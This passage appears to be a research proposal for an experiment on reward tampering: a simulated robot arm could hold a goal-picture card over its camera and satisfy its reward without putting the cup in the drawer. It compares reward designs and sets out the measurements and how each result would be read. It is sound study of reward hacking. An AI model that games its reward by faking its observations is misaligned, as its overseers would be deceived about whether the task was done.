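The missing experiment could use a simulated arm, a cup, a drawer and a card printed with the goal picture. The arm could hold the card in front of its camera, which should take fewer steps than moving the cup. The simulator would record where the cup is and whether the card covers the lens, and no part of the agent would receive this record.

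The agent would be a planner like LeWorldModel, in nine versions that combine three ways of training the encoder with three sources of reward. The encoder could

- learn only from prediction and then freeze,
- keep learning from prediction, or
- keep learning from prediction, reward and value losses together.

The reward could be

- the distance from the predicted frame's encoding to that of a goal picture,
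- the distance from a history-based belief state to the one at the end of a clip in which the cup really went into the drawer, or
- the output of a reward head trained on a program that checks the camera image.

Some training sequences must show the card going up and coming down, with the cup sometimes in the drawer and sometimes not. Without them, a planner might leave the card alone only because its model can't predict what the card does. Every version would also be tested on the same problems with the card out of reach, to measure how much of any failure the card causes. Ten training runs per version would be sensible, since You et al. saw success differ by 14 points between runs.

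The main measurements would be the true success rate and the share of episodes that end with the lens covered and the cup elsewhere. An agent acting at random would give the baseline for that share, because Metoyer's failing agents often pressed the reset without clearly seeking it. The researchers would test whether a small classifier can read the cup's location from the latent state while the card is up. They would also score a fixed set of stored clips after every model update, and execute the plan after every planning iteration, as Tian and colleagues did.

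| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The planner with the goal-picture reward uses the card, and the one with the belief reward doesn't | Belief-based rewards remove the incentive here, and distances to a picture don't |
| The planner with the belief reward uses the card, and the classifier can locate the cup | The belief state holds the fact, but the reward misreads it |
| The planner with the belief reward uses the card, and the classifier can't locate the cup | The beliefs don't bear on the task |
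| Card use rises only in versions that keep learning, as the scores of stored clips shift | The reward function isn't fixed |
| No planner uses the card, but plans fail despite low predicted costs | The problem is adversarial plans, not tampering |
| No planner uses the card, and the model can't predict the card's image | The experiment hasn't tested the incentive |

A tenth version could train a policy on the belief reward instead of planning with it. If that policy used the card and the planner didn't, the difference would come from the planner choosing actions by evaluating them.

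The researchers should also register their predictions in advance. Metoyer did so and reported that the results did not support 9 of 23 hypotheses. With nine versions and several measurements, some pattern in the table would probably appear by chance, and registered predictions make such a pattern easier to discount.
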